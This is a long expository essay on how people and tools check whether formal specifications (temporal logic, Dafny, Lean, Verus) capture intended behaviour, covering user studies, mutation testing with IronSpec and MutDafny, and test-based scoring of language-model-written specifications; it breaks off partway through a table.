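The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time. Researchers use it to constrain robots and other autonomous systems. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment in it.

Suppose an agent on a grid wins a game if it reaches a target within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent. Let d be its distance from the nearest opponent and r its distance from the target. A specification for this game is:

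```
G[0,30] (d > 1)  and  F[0,30] (r < 1)
```

The G part requires the agent to stay more than one square away from every opponent for the whole game, and the F part requires it to reach the target at some step. Every plan that meets both requirements wins. If someone writes G[0,20] by mistake, the formula looks much the same, and many plans that meet it still win. But the specification is too weak, because it allows an agent still on its way to the target at step 25 to move within one square of an opponent and lose.

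Siu and colleagues used a slightly harder game, capture the flag, in which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting map and a specification, and had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that met the specification. They could answer that the specification was valid, too strong (no plan could meet it), or too weak (some plan could meet it and still lose).

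Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5, plus 67 cents for every correct answer, and the best scorer got another $25. Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers emailed formal methods groups to find experts. Some volunteers claimed to know formal logic because they could do everyday arithmetic, so the researchers lowered their self-ratings. That left 13 people familiar with formal methods and 49 who were not.

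The specifications were written as raw formulas, English text, or decision trees, which machine learning researchers often describe as easy for people to interpret. The English text put each condition on a separate line and used indentation to show how the conditions nested. Everyone first read an explanation of the notation and did practice questions with feedback.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50%. The scoring was a little harsh, since participants who recognized a bad specification but picked the wrong reason got no credit.

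Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large). So people tended to approve what they read, and they missed the kind of error that a verifier also misses, like the gap in IronFleet's specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also cite older psychology experiments in which people took longer to process negative information than positive.

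The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text and several wrote that it helped to have the symbols spelled out. Scores tended to be slightly lower on longer and more deeply nested specifications, but the difference was not significant, and none of the specifications was long.

### What training changed

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the more familiar person always scored higher. Scores also varied a lot among the 13 trained participants.

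Training raised confidence more than accuracy. The 13 trained participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though a group this small could have missed a modest difference. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A manager could not have used these reviewers' confidence to decide whose verdict to trust.

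Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods experts spend their time writing specifications and proving things about them, and get little practice at searching a specification for what it wrongly permits. This result therefore doesn't show that experts can't read formulas. The researchers think that auditors or quality assurance staff, whose job is to look for broken rules, might do better. All the participants were also new to the game, and nothing bad happened after a wrong answer. The researchers decline to predict from the game how people would do with real robots.

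The experiment is still better evidence than the papers whose claim it tested. Siu and colleagues collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable by people. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

The result applies only partly to the specifications in Dafny or Lean that most verified software uses. A postcondition for sorting is probably easier to judge, because it compares one input with one output and the reader doesn't have to imagine a path across a map. But the reader still has to consider everything the specification allows, including behaviour nobody would produce on purpose.

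### Making people show their work

A year later, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), from the same group, tried to fix the problem in a paper also called *STL*. They used the idea from teaching that students learn more when they have to do something with the material. Their 55 participants played the simpler game with the target and the 30 steps. Each judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, answering only "valid" or "invalid".

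Two groups had to draw paths on the map before they could answer. Participants had to draw three winning paths that met the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that met it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked each path against the specification and rejected any that broke it. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

| Group | Correct answers | Time taken |
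|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, software checked them | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out eight people who gave up. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so participants spent nearly twice as long on the task for no reliable gain. Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy in the earlier experiment was 45%, but those participants had three answers to choose from and a harder game, so the rise doesn't mean people improved.

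I suspect the design explains part of the failure. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to meet, so some people were misreading the specifications. But when a specification was invalid, the people who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning paths, then took those as evidence that no losing path existed, which three examples can't establish.

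One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. If the rules prevented that, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to arrive in time. A reader can check a Dafny postcondition the same way, by looking for the most trivial or most destructive program that would satisfy it, such as `return [];` for the sorting method. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the reviewer.

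In the follow-up, whether a specification was valid no longer had a significant effect on accuracy, so the evidence for a tendency to approve comes mainly from the 2023 data. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this relationship was stronger on the questions they got wrong.

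### A formula with "until" in it

Readers also go wrong on much shorter formulas. Linear temporal logic is a simpler relative of signal temporal logic, without measurements or time intervals, and engineers use it to describe sequences of states. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logic*, spent more than two years surveying students and researchers to find out how they misread it. Until, written U, is one of the operators that gave people trouble:

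```
red U green
```

This formula requires green to come on at some point, and red to be on at every moment before that. The English sentence "Keep the red light on until the green one comes on" seems satisfied if green never comes on and red stays on forever, but the formula is false in that case. The English also suggests that red goes off when green comes on, but the formula allows both lights to stay on together. If green is on from the start, the formula is true even if red never comes on.

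According to Siu and colleagues' summary of these surveys, people also misunderstood the Finally operator, overlooked F and G operators that were in the formula, and assumed others that were not. They made many mistakes when turning English into formulas but did fairly well when turning formulas into English. This is encouraging for reviewers, who mostly read formulas, though someone can correctly translate the formula above as "red until green" and still misunderstand what it means for the lights.

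In part of their work, Greenman and colleagues asked people whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment. The comparison is rough because Greenman's participants were students in a logic course and researchers who knew the notation, and they chose between two answers instead of three. Still, it makes sense that checking one sequence is easier than thinking about all of them. Even on this task, in one round of the survey, participants were not significantly more often right than wrong about sequences that violated the formula.

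Older studies of Z, a specification language based on set theory, found something similar. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students of formal specification recognised the symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another, by Vinter and colleagues, trained computer scientists reasoned with the shortcuts people use in ordinary conversation, especially when a formula mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

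### Engineers at Bosch

Bosch, an automotive supplier, asked its own engineers about a narrower problem. When a team divides a system into components, it also divides the specification, and the component specifications together may not guarantee the original one. For instance, if an airbag has to fire within 30 milliseconds and the specifications allow the sensor 20 and the controller 15, both can meet their specifications and the airbag can still fire late. A model checker, a verifier that explores the states a system can reach, can detect this kind of inconsistency and output a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the specification.

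Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, surveyed 41 of these engineers, who reported difficulty with formal notation, with identifying inconsistent specifications and with keeping specifications consistent when dividing them up. Most still thought formal verification could make systems safer.

Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods then took part in an experiment in which they saw a model checker's raw output, followed by a version in which a tool named the faulty components and highlighted the relevant states. The majority said that the explained version helped them understand the results better and faster. The plan for the study, *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), also called for participants to pick out the inconsistent specifications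 from a list, give the cause and propose a repair, which tests comprehension directly. But the study had no control group, a limitation stated in the plan. Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

More importantly for validation, the Bosch engineers were comparing one formal specification with another. The model checker had already found the inconsistency, and the engineers only had to understand it. If 30 milliseconds is the wrong limit for the airbag, the components can still be consistent with it, and neither the model checker nor the explanation will reveal the error.

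### Approving examples instead of formulas

TiCoder asks people to judge a program's results instead of reading formulas. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests from a request in English. TiCoder then looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right, wrong or undefined.

Lahiri gives the request "Find the shared elements from two lists" as an example. TiCoder proposes the output [2,3] for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the user agrees. It then proposes [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and the user says no. The user evidently wants each shared element once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

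In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of model-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and most preferred it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement is much larger than any that Hurley and colleagues got by having people draw paths.

The 15 developers judged code with the help of examples. They did not read specifications in Dafny or temporal logic, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often a developer would notice that a postcondition is too weak. It does suggest that people are good at saying what the answer should be for a given input. The user in Lahiri's example never had to think about duplicates in general, because TiCoder showed them a list with duplicates. Hurley and colleagues' participants had to come up with the revealing path themselves, and often they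 didn't.

For the same reason, TiCoder misses any misreading of the request that all the candidate programs share, since they then have no disagreement for it to ask about. The approved tests also make a very weak specification on their own. For example, the two answers above leave open whether the result should follow the order of the first list or the second.

The same idea could work for temporal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that works out a formula by asking a person to label example sequences and answer questions in plain language. The paper leaves a study with human users and the handling of wrong labels to future work. Greenman and colleagues' results suggest that people would label some examples wrongly.

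### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how good a specification looks takes much less work than testing whether they can spot a bad one. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in *SpecSyn*, as part of evaluating a system that uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. They took 14 functions and collected five specifications for each, one written by hand and four by different automatic systems. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated each specification from 1 to 5, without knowing where it came from, on how much it helped them understand the program and on how well it captured what the program was intended to do.

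The researchers also used a verifier to measure how much of the handwritten specifications each system reproduced. The last column gives this share when the systems used GPT-5, averaged over the whole benchmark and not just the 14 rated functions.

| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures the intended function | Handwritten specification covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
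| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Written by hand | 3.99 | 3.95 | The reference |

The ratings pick out the systems that did badly but don't distinguish among the other three rows, where the differences are not significant. By the verifier's measure, SpecGen missed 40% of the handwritten specifications and SpecSyn missed 24%, yet the students rated both about as highly as the originals. The 14 functions may have been easier than the rest, because the researchers chose only functions for which every system had produced something. Even so, I wouldn't take a rating of 4 as a sign that nothing is missing.

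A missing clause doesn't make a specification harder to read, and may make it easier. Nobody had planted errors for the students to find, so the study's scores don't show whether a student who gave a 4 had checked every case or skimmed. The students were also comparing the specification with code, so a specification that accurately described a bug in the code could still get a high rating.

In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the English text highest but judged it no more accurately than the alternatives. To measure error detection, researchers need specifications known to be right or wrong, and a count of how many wrong ones people accept and how many right ones they reject.

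### Reviewing specifications written by language models

Few studies have measured how reliably people judge specifications that a language model has written in Dafny, Lean, Verus (a verifier for Rust) or JML (a specification language for Java), though this is now the case that matters most. The closest recent work measures other things.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with seven master's students who had six weeks of experience with Dafny. Each did six tasks, some by hand and some with a tool that generated the missing preconditions, postconditions and proof hints. With the tool they succeeded more often and finished faster. But unlike developers in real work, the students were given tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so they did not have to judge that for themselves.

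*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) had students solve two Dafny problems with ChatGPT's help. In one part of each problem, students wrote code for a given specification. In another, they wrote both the specification and the code from an English description. The latter part comes closer to validation, since a student could accept a specification from ChatGPT that did not match the English description. However, the study examined how students solve such problems with a model's help, and it did not give them faulty specifications to catch.

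Experts can also misjudge a specification. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification generated by GPT-4 that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" but that automatic scoring later showed to be too weak.

The most useful numbers come from a review, not a controlled study, of the 300-problem test set in *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper about training models to write specifications in Lean. One author with Lean experience read all 300 problems alongside their English descriptions, without help from any model. The researchers confirmed errors in 22 problems (7.3%), and this reviewer had found nearly all of them.

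They also tried to prove theorems about the same problems, which gave them a separate way to find errors. The two methods found errors in 14 specifications: nine by review alone, two by proof attempts alone, and three by both. The reviewer therefore caught 12 of the 14, a higher share than 45% or 65%, but the 14 include only errors that somebody found. A fairer test is how many of the five errors found by proof attempts the reviewer also caught, which was three.

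If the two methods find errors independently, the total can be estimated from their overlap, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. One method found 12 errors, the other found 5, and both found 3 of the same errors, so the total is about 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, which would leave six errors that neither method found. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be very different. The methods also may not be independent, since an error that is obvious to a reader may also block a proof.

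So one careful person with the English description probably misses a fair share of the errors. But in the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, a proof against the wrong statement had already succeeded.

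## IronSpec: testing the specification itself

Reviewers often approve a faulty specification because they never think of the case that would expose it. IronSpec, which Goldweber and colleagues published in 2024 as an extension to Dafny, helps developers find such cases. It combines an automatic sanity check, a method for writing small proofs about particular cases, and a search that changes the specification slightly and tests whether the program still verifies.

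### A quick check for missing connections

A method's result should normally depend on its input. The sanity check flags any part of a method's input or output that its postconditions leave out. A flag is serious if no postcondition depends on the input or none constrains the output, milder if the postconditions constrain only part of the output, and mildest if they use only part of the input. The sorting specification that accepts `return [];` gets a serious flag because its one postcondition mentions only the output.

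The check is about 300 lines of code and never runs the verifier, yet it led to five of the ten defects that Goldweber and colleagues found in real systems. In TrueSat, a solver for logic problems, a serious warning immediately showed that the specification let a program ignore its input when building a formula. Milder warnings led to the other four defects, each in less than an hour of further work.

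Two of those four were in the AWS encryption library. The postconditions of its Encrypt method covered only some of the fields in the result, and those of the smaller methods it calls were not visible from outside. A version of Encrypt that returned a single zero byte for every message would therefore have verified, and so would a similar version of Decrypt. The library's actual code appeared to be correct. This mistake seems easy to make when a result has many fields, and the researchers advise developers to specify every field.

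The check is shallow because it tests only whether a formula mentions the input. Adding `|output| == |input|` to the faulty sorting specification would remove the serious flag, but the specification would still accept [0,0,0,0] as the sorted version of [1,6,7,2].

### Proofs about single cases

A spec-testing proof does for a specification roughly what a unit test does for a program. The developer picks an input and an output, decides whether the specification should accept the pair, and has Dafny prove it. This one, adapted from the paper, tests the faulty sorting specification, which it calls `SortSpec`:

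```
lemma RejectsLostElement(input: seq<int>, sorted: seq<int>)
  requires input == [42, 1, 500]
  requires sorted == [42, 500]
  ensures !SortSpec(input, sorted)
{ }
```

A lemma is a statement for Dafny to prove, and the empty braces mean that the developer offers no help with the proof. The `!` means "not", so the lemma claims that the specification rejects an output that has lost the 1. Dafny fails to prove it, but Dafny also fails to prove some true statements. Goldweber and colleagues therefore recommend first deleting the `!`. Dafny then proves the lemma, which shows that the specification accepts [42,500]. Adding the multiset postcondition makes the original lemma true.

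Developers need cases that the specification should accept as well as cases that it should reject. The researchers wrote 21 proofs of such cases for sorting and tried them on ten faulty specifications. The proofs about wrong outputs missed some faults, and the proofs about right outputs missed others. Two of the 21 proofs caught no faults. Across five small specifications, the researchers wrote 70 proofs, which caught every error they had planted. Only 21 of the 70 needed help from a person, averaging 1.7 extra lines.

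Spec-testing proofs don't require a finished program, so a developer can use them to catch an impossible specification before spending months trying to prove that code meets it. But someone still has to think of the test cases, such as a list with a missing element.

### Changing the specification and keeping the program

Mutation testing comes from ordinary software testing, where testers make copies of a program, each with one small error, and run their tests on every copy. If the tests pass on a faulty copy, the tests missed that error. IronSpec makes small changes to the specification instead and leaves the program and its proof unchanged. If the program still verifies against a stricter specification, it does more than the original specification requires, as IronFleet's server did when it removed duplicate requests.

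IronSpec can make nine kinds of change, such as replacing one comparison with another, swapping a variable name or negating an expression. It makes one change per mutant, and this produced 50 mutants of the faulty sorting postcondition. One possible mutant replaces `output[i] <= output[i+1]` with `output[i] < output[i+1]`, which forbids repeats in the output.

IronSpec first discards mutants that are no stricter than the original, by having Dafny attempt this lemma:

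```
lemma IsAtLeastAsWeak(p: Params)
  requires OriginalPredicate(p)
  ensures MutatedPredicate(p)
```

If Dafny proves the lemma, everything that satisfies the original specification also satisfies the mutant. The program is then certain to satisfy the mutant, so the developer learns nothing when it does. IronSpec keeps the mutant that forbids repeats, because [1,2,2] satisfies the original specification but not the mutant.

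IronSpec compares whole specifications because making one part stricter can make the whole looser. Suppose a mutation changes `0 <= i` to `0 < i` in the sorting postcondition. The new comparison is stricter, but the rule no longer applies to the first pair of numbers, so [9,1,2] now passes. IronSpec discards this mutant because the specification as a whole is looser.

For preconditions, IronSpec looks for looser mutants that still verify, rather than stricter ones. A stricter precondition gives the program fewer inputs to handle, so a program that verified before will still verify. If a method with `requires x > 0` also verifies with `requires x >= 0`, the proof doesn't depend on excluding zero, and the developer should ask whether callers might want to pass zero.

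IronSpec next removes mutants that the change has made vacuous, then runs the full proof against each remaining mutant. A single run of the largest proofs takes about an hour, so the researchers used a cluster of 21 servers. When several surviving mutants are related, IronSpec shows the developer only the strictest.

The faulty sorting specification produced one surviving mutant when the program was `return [];` and none when the program sorted correctly. Goldweber and colleagues attribute the second result to the correct program's loop invariants (conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop), which made the proof fail. In any case, none of the nine kinds of change could have supplied the missing multiset line. The mutant search thus missed a textbook error that the sanity check catches immediately.

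### Why a survivor is only a hint

Suppose a specification requires a table to have room for at least n entries, and the program always makes room for n + 1. The mutant that requires room for more than n will survive. Nobody needs to fix anything, because the specification is meant to leave the program some freedom.

To interpret a surviving mutant, the developer works out which behaviour the original specification allows and the mutant forbids, then writes a spec-testing proof for an example of that behaviour. Comparing the two specifications also reduces the amount of reading. In one system, the difference between a 22-line specification and its mutant was a single condition. Somebody still has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

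The researchers tested 14 specifications: six of their own, two small faulty ones from earlier research and six from real verified systems. Of the 61 mutants that survived, they classed 13 as false alarms. This rate makes the method look more accurate than it was on real systems, because 36 of the survivors came from the small specifications with known errors and none of those was a false alarm. Of the 25 survivors from real systems, 13 were false alarms, three pointed to parts of a specification that nothing else used, and nine led to defects.

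All six real systems had at least one defect, and the developers of each confirmed them.

| System | What it does | Defects | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | Solves logic problems | 2 | Sanity check |
| Eth2.0 | Formal description of the Ethereum protocol | 1 | Sanity check |
| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts data | 2 | Sanity check |
| QBFT | Lets computers agree on a blockchain's contents | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
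| Distributed Validator | Lets a group share one Ethereum validator's duties | 1 | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd | Serves files over a network | 1 | Mutation |

The sanity check, the simplest part of IronSpec, found half the defects, while mutation, the most elaborate, found two. Goldweber and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison, so these counts don't show which part a developer should use first. But the sanity check takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it.

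### A file server that may always fail

daisy-nfsd is a verified file server. IronSpec made 35 mutants of the specification for GETATTR, the request for a file's attributes, and 119 for WRITE, in under five minutes each. One GETATTR mutant and three WRITE mutants survived. They showed that a server could answer these requests with an error every time and still meet the specification. A file server has to be able to report errors, since a disk can fill up, so a reader could easily approve a specification that allows them.

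One of the WRITE survivors was a false alarm about ghost state, variables that exist only for the proof and not at run time. The server's developers confirmed that changing this state differently would do no harm, but acknowledged that this was not immediately obvious.

The researchers needed one to two hours from first looking at the code to being confident of the defect. Mutation took minutes, and they spent the rest of the time understanding the server and working out what the surviving mutants meant. The developers already knew of the weakness and called it subtle.

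### Three errors that cancelled out

The three QBFT defects had hidden each other. QBFT lets a group of computers agree on each new block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. A computer approves a block with a signature called a commit seal, and the block becomes final once it has enough seals. The safety proof shows that honest computers never end up with inconsistent chains, given a formal description of what an adversary can do. This description works like a precondition, because the less it lets the adversary do, the less the proof guarantees.

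The adversary in this description could copy seals from only some types of message, whereas a real attacker can copy them from any message it receives. The researchers found this restriction when they tried to prove that an adversary could receive a proposal containing seals and send those seals in a different message. The proof failed, and the verifier accepted the opposite statement.

The description also wrongly let the adversary propose a block with the seals of honest computers even if it had never received them, which amounts to forging signatures. A third defect concerned a function for creating new blocks, which had a specification but no code. The specification allowed even an honest computer to propose a block that already carried a full set of seals.

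Unearned seals could therefore enter the system in proposals, but the adversary could not copy them out and use them, so the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers removed the restriction on copying, the proof failed. They then constructed a concrete case in which the system violated its safety property, and the developers confirmed it.

Mutation did not expose these defects directly. IronSpec made 276 mutants of three parts of the environment's description, taking 80 to 162 minutes on each part, and 14 survived. Eleven restricted the adversary further, and the researchers counted these as false alarms because a safety proof that holds against one adversary also holds against a weaker one. Some showed that the proof would pass with no adversary at all, which made the researchers suspect that the adversary was already too limited. Writing a full set of spec-testing proofs took from a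 few hours to several days for each of the largest systems.

### Changing the code instead

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, which a software engineering conference published in 2026, keep the specification fixed and damage the code. If the damaged program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. Their example is a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common, with a postcondition along these lines:

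```
ensures forall x :: x in result
          ==> InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x)
```

The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. Deleting the code that adds elements leaves a method that always returns an empty list, and Dafny accepts it. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixes the specification by also requiring every element that is in both arrays to be in the result.

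IronSpec could make the same replacement but would probably not flag it, because the stricter postcondition needs an extra loop invariant and IronSpec reuses the old proof, which lacks one. Mutating the code avoids this problem, but a mutated program can fail to verify because it breaks a loop invariant, even if it satisfies the postcondition.

MutDafny can make 40 kinds of change to a program. Amaral and colleagues adapted 30 from mutation tools for other languages and derived the other ten from fixes in public Dafny projects, after reviewing 1,475 commits that looked like corrections. The ten include swapping two neighbouring statements and swapping two arguments in a call. Specifications caught mutants made by these ten significantly less often than those made by the adapted 30, which suggests that ordinary mutation tools underestimate the mistakes Dafny programmers make.

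On 794 Dafny programs, MutDafny generated 118,458 mutants. The verifier rejected 76,517 of them and accepted 30,459, and the rest were invalid or timed out. Of those accepted, 11,035 were in methods that had postconditions. One person examined 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen files:

| What the surviving mutant turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
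| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 useful survivors came from five weak specifications. Four of the five belonged to programs written by language models, and other researchers had already reported three of those. The review took eight hours, about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, one person would need nearly eight working weeks to review all 11,035. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to avoid such a long review by checking each new component as they write it.

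Smart contract developers can do the same with Certora's *Gambit*, which mutates contracts written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. A companion tool runs Certora's verifier on the mutants and displays which rules caught each one. This would help developers find vacuous rules in particular, since those can never catch a mutant. According to Goldweber and colleagues, the Notional flaw prompted Certora to look for ways of testing specifications.

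### Equivalent mutants

More than half of the surviving mutants that Amaral and colleagues examined were equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that counts from 0 to n in steps of one behaves the same whether it continues while `i < n` or while `i != n`, so no specification of the results can reject this mutant. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, because no general method exists for deciding whether two programs behave alike. This is one reason that Goldweber and colleagues mutate specifications instead, since Dafny can often prove which of two specifications is stricter.

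Some surviving mutants behave differently but are harmless. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, gives the example of a mutant that changes a field the specification deliberately leaves free. A specification that rejected this mutant would be over-fitted to one way of writing the answer. The benchmark therefore requires specifications to reject 80% of mutants, not all of them.

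*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the sifting by running each surviving mutant and the original program on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the mutant is not equivalent to the original, and the specification allows two different answers for that input. One method in the paper's data is meant to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, so a mutant that always returns 0 verifies. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

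DafnyCert can also prove that a specification allows only one result for each input. It generates a method that calls the original twice with equal inputs and requires equal results. Dafny uses only the specification when it verifies a call, so a successful proof means that all programs that meet the specification return the same result for the same input.

Silva and colleagues applied both techniques to 3,910 methods from two research benchmarks and found that 3,323 had specifications allowing more than one answer. Among VeriEquivBench's single-method programs, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak in this sense. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, 20 of the 218 human-assigned labels were wrong, and 19 of those errors were weak specifications labelled strong. These are benchmark programs, so the proportions are limited evidence about software in use.

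A specification can correctly allow more than one answer. For example, the specification of a method that returns the shared elements of two arrays may reasonably leave their order open, but DafnyCert would still classify it as weak. A specification that allows exactly one answer can also be wrong, if that answer is not the intended one.

### What a person still has to supply

Mutation and DafnyCert show that a specification permits some behaviour, but a person must then judge whether it was intended. There may be nobody who can judge this, or people may disagree, as IronFleet's developers did with Fonseca and colleagues.

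Mutation also doesn't help when the program and the specification share a misunderstanding. One example is the method that should remove the first element of an array but whose specification and code both remove the last. The sanity check passes because the postcondition defines the whole output in terms of the input. Mutating the specification produces no useful stricter version that the code still satisfies, because the code already does exactly what the original requires. Any change to the code that alters the result fails to verify, and DafnyCert would certify the specification as strong.

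A spec-testing proof would expose the error if its author started from the requirement and wrote that [1,6,7,2] should become [6,7,2]. If the person or language model that misread the requirement also chose the expected answer, the proof would test for [1,6,7] and succeed.

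## Scoring specifications with tests and wrong answers

Benchmarks for code-writing models usually come with tests that the model doesn't see, each pairing an input with its right output. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses these tests to score specifications. A good specification should hold for every pair and fail when the output is changed to a wrong one. IronSpec's spec-testing proofs work in much the same way, but a person has to choose each case, whereas Lahiri's tool takes the right outputs from the benchmark and generates the wrong ones itself.

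Write φ(x, y) for the postcondition, with x the input and y the output. First, φ(i, o) has to hold for every test with input i and output o. The score for rejecting wrong behaviour is then

(altered outputs that φ rejects) ÷ (all altered outputs)

The tool makes up to five altered versions of each output. It drops an element from a list or inserts a random one, flips Booleans, adds to or subtracts from whole numbers, and replaces a character in a string or appends one. None of this requires a finished program, so a developer can score a specification before anyone has written code for it.

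### The shared elements of two lists

One of the specifications that Lahiri scored is for a method that finds the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote it, and the researchers who built the dataset had labelled it strong. Its first postcondition has the same one-way arrow, `==>`, that MutDafny exposed by damaging the code, so shared elements can be missing from the result. A second postcondition forbids repeats. For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] the right answer is [2,3]. This is what happens to that answer and to some altered versions of it, before and after the repair that turns `==>` into `<==>`:

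| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3,2] | Accepts | Accepts |

Excluding the last row, the original specification rejects two of the four wrong answers and the repaired one rejects all four. The answer in the last row, [3,2], isn't wrong, because the requirement doesn't mention order. A tool that counted it as wrong would score the repaired specification four out of five, even though the specification should accept it. Lahiri makes the same point about his own test for this method, where the expected answer is [4,5] but [5,4] would also be correct.

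He gives the original specification a score of 0.6, but the number depends heavily on how the tool alters the answers. If the tool only dropped elements from [2,3], the specification would accept every altered answer and score 0. If it only inserted elements, the specification would score 1, because every altered answer would contain a repeat or a number that isn't shared. Whether the specification accepts a particular wrong answer doesn't depend on the tool, so the score is more useful for finding wrong answers that get accepted than for ranking two specifications that score 0.6 and 0.7.

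### Proving a case instead of running it

In Python, a tool can check a postcondition by running it. Dafny's `forall x` ranges over every integer, so it cannot be run as written, and Lahiri uses the verifier instead. His tool replaces the method's body with statements that fix the two arrays to the test's values and set the result to [4,5], then has Dafny try to prove the postconditions. It then repeats the check with the result set to [4].

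If Dafny proves the second version, the specification has accepted a wrong answer. If Dafny fails to prove it, the tool counts the wrong answer as rejected, although a verifier can also fail to prove something true. Lahiri defends this by pointing out that the tool reaches this step only after Dafny has proved the same postconditions for the right answer. Since the two problems differ in a single value, he conjectures that the same reasoning should work for both.

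Even single cases can be hard to prove. Dafny needed extra lines comparing the arrays element by element before it could prove the example above. To show that 97 is prime, it has to check every smaller number, which it doesn't do without help. A recursive definition, such as a count of the true values in an array, has to be unrolled once per element. Lahiri could score 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset, so his results describe the ones that are easy for Dafny to reason about.

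For those 64, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it, with a few exceptions. In three of the exceptions, the label was wrong. One was the shared-elements method. Another method was meant to return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but its specification only required a result at least as large as every difference, so returning a million would satisfy it for most lists.

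In at least three other cases, a specification failed because the test's expected answer was wrong. Someone copying the tests from Python had written 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. (Lahiri's 2026 article counts only two such errors.) When a specification and a test disagree, a person still has to find out which one is wrong.

The tests also caught GPT-4 misreading an ambiguous task, "remove duplicates". The task was meant to remove every copy of any repeated number, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each. It failed the tests, which had been written for the intended meaning before GPT-4 saw the task.

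### Wrong answers from programming contests

Random alterations only crudely imitate programmers' mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses mistakes that people actually made. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can try to break it with an awkward input, which Codeforces calls a hack.

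The researchers use the site's response to each hack to determine what a specification should do with it. The precondition should reject the input if Codeforces rules it invalid and accept it otherwise. For a valid input, the site also runs the program under attack and uses a checker to judge its output. The postcondition should accept the output if the checker does and reject it otherwise. This avoids the problem with [3,2], because each contest problem's checker can accept an unusual answer that is right, so the researchers don't have to assume that every different answer is wrong.

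The paper illustrates the four kinds of error with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. Positions count from zero, and the answer is −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last | The list [10,20,20,20,30] | Accept the input |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | The list [3,2,3] | Reject the input |
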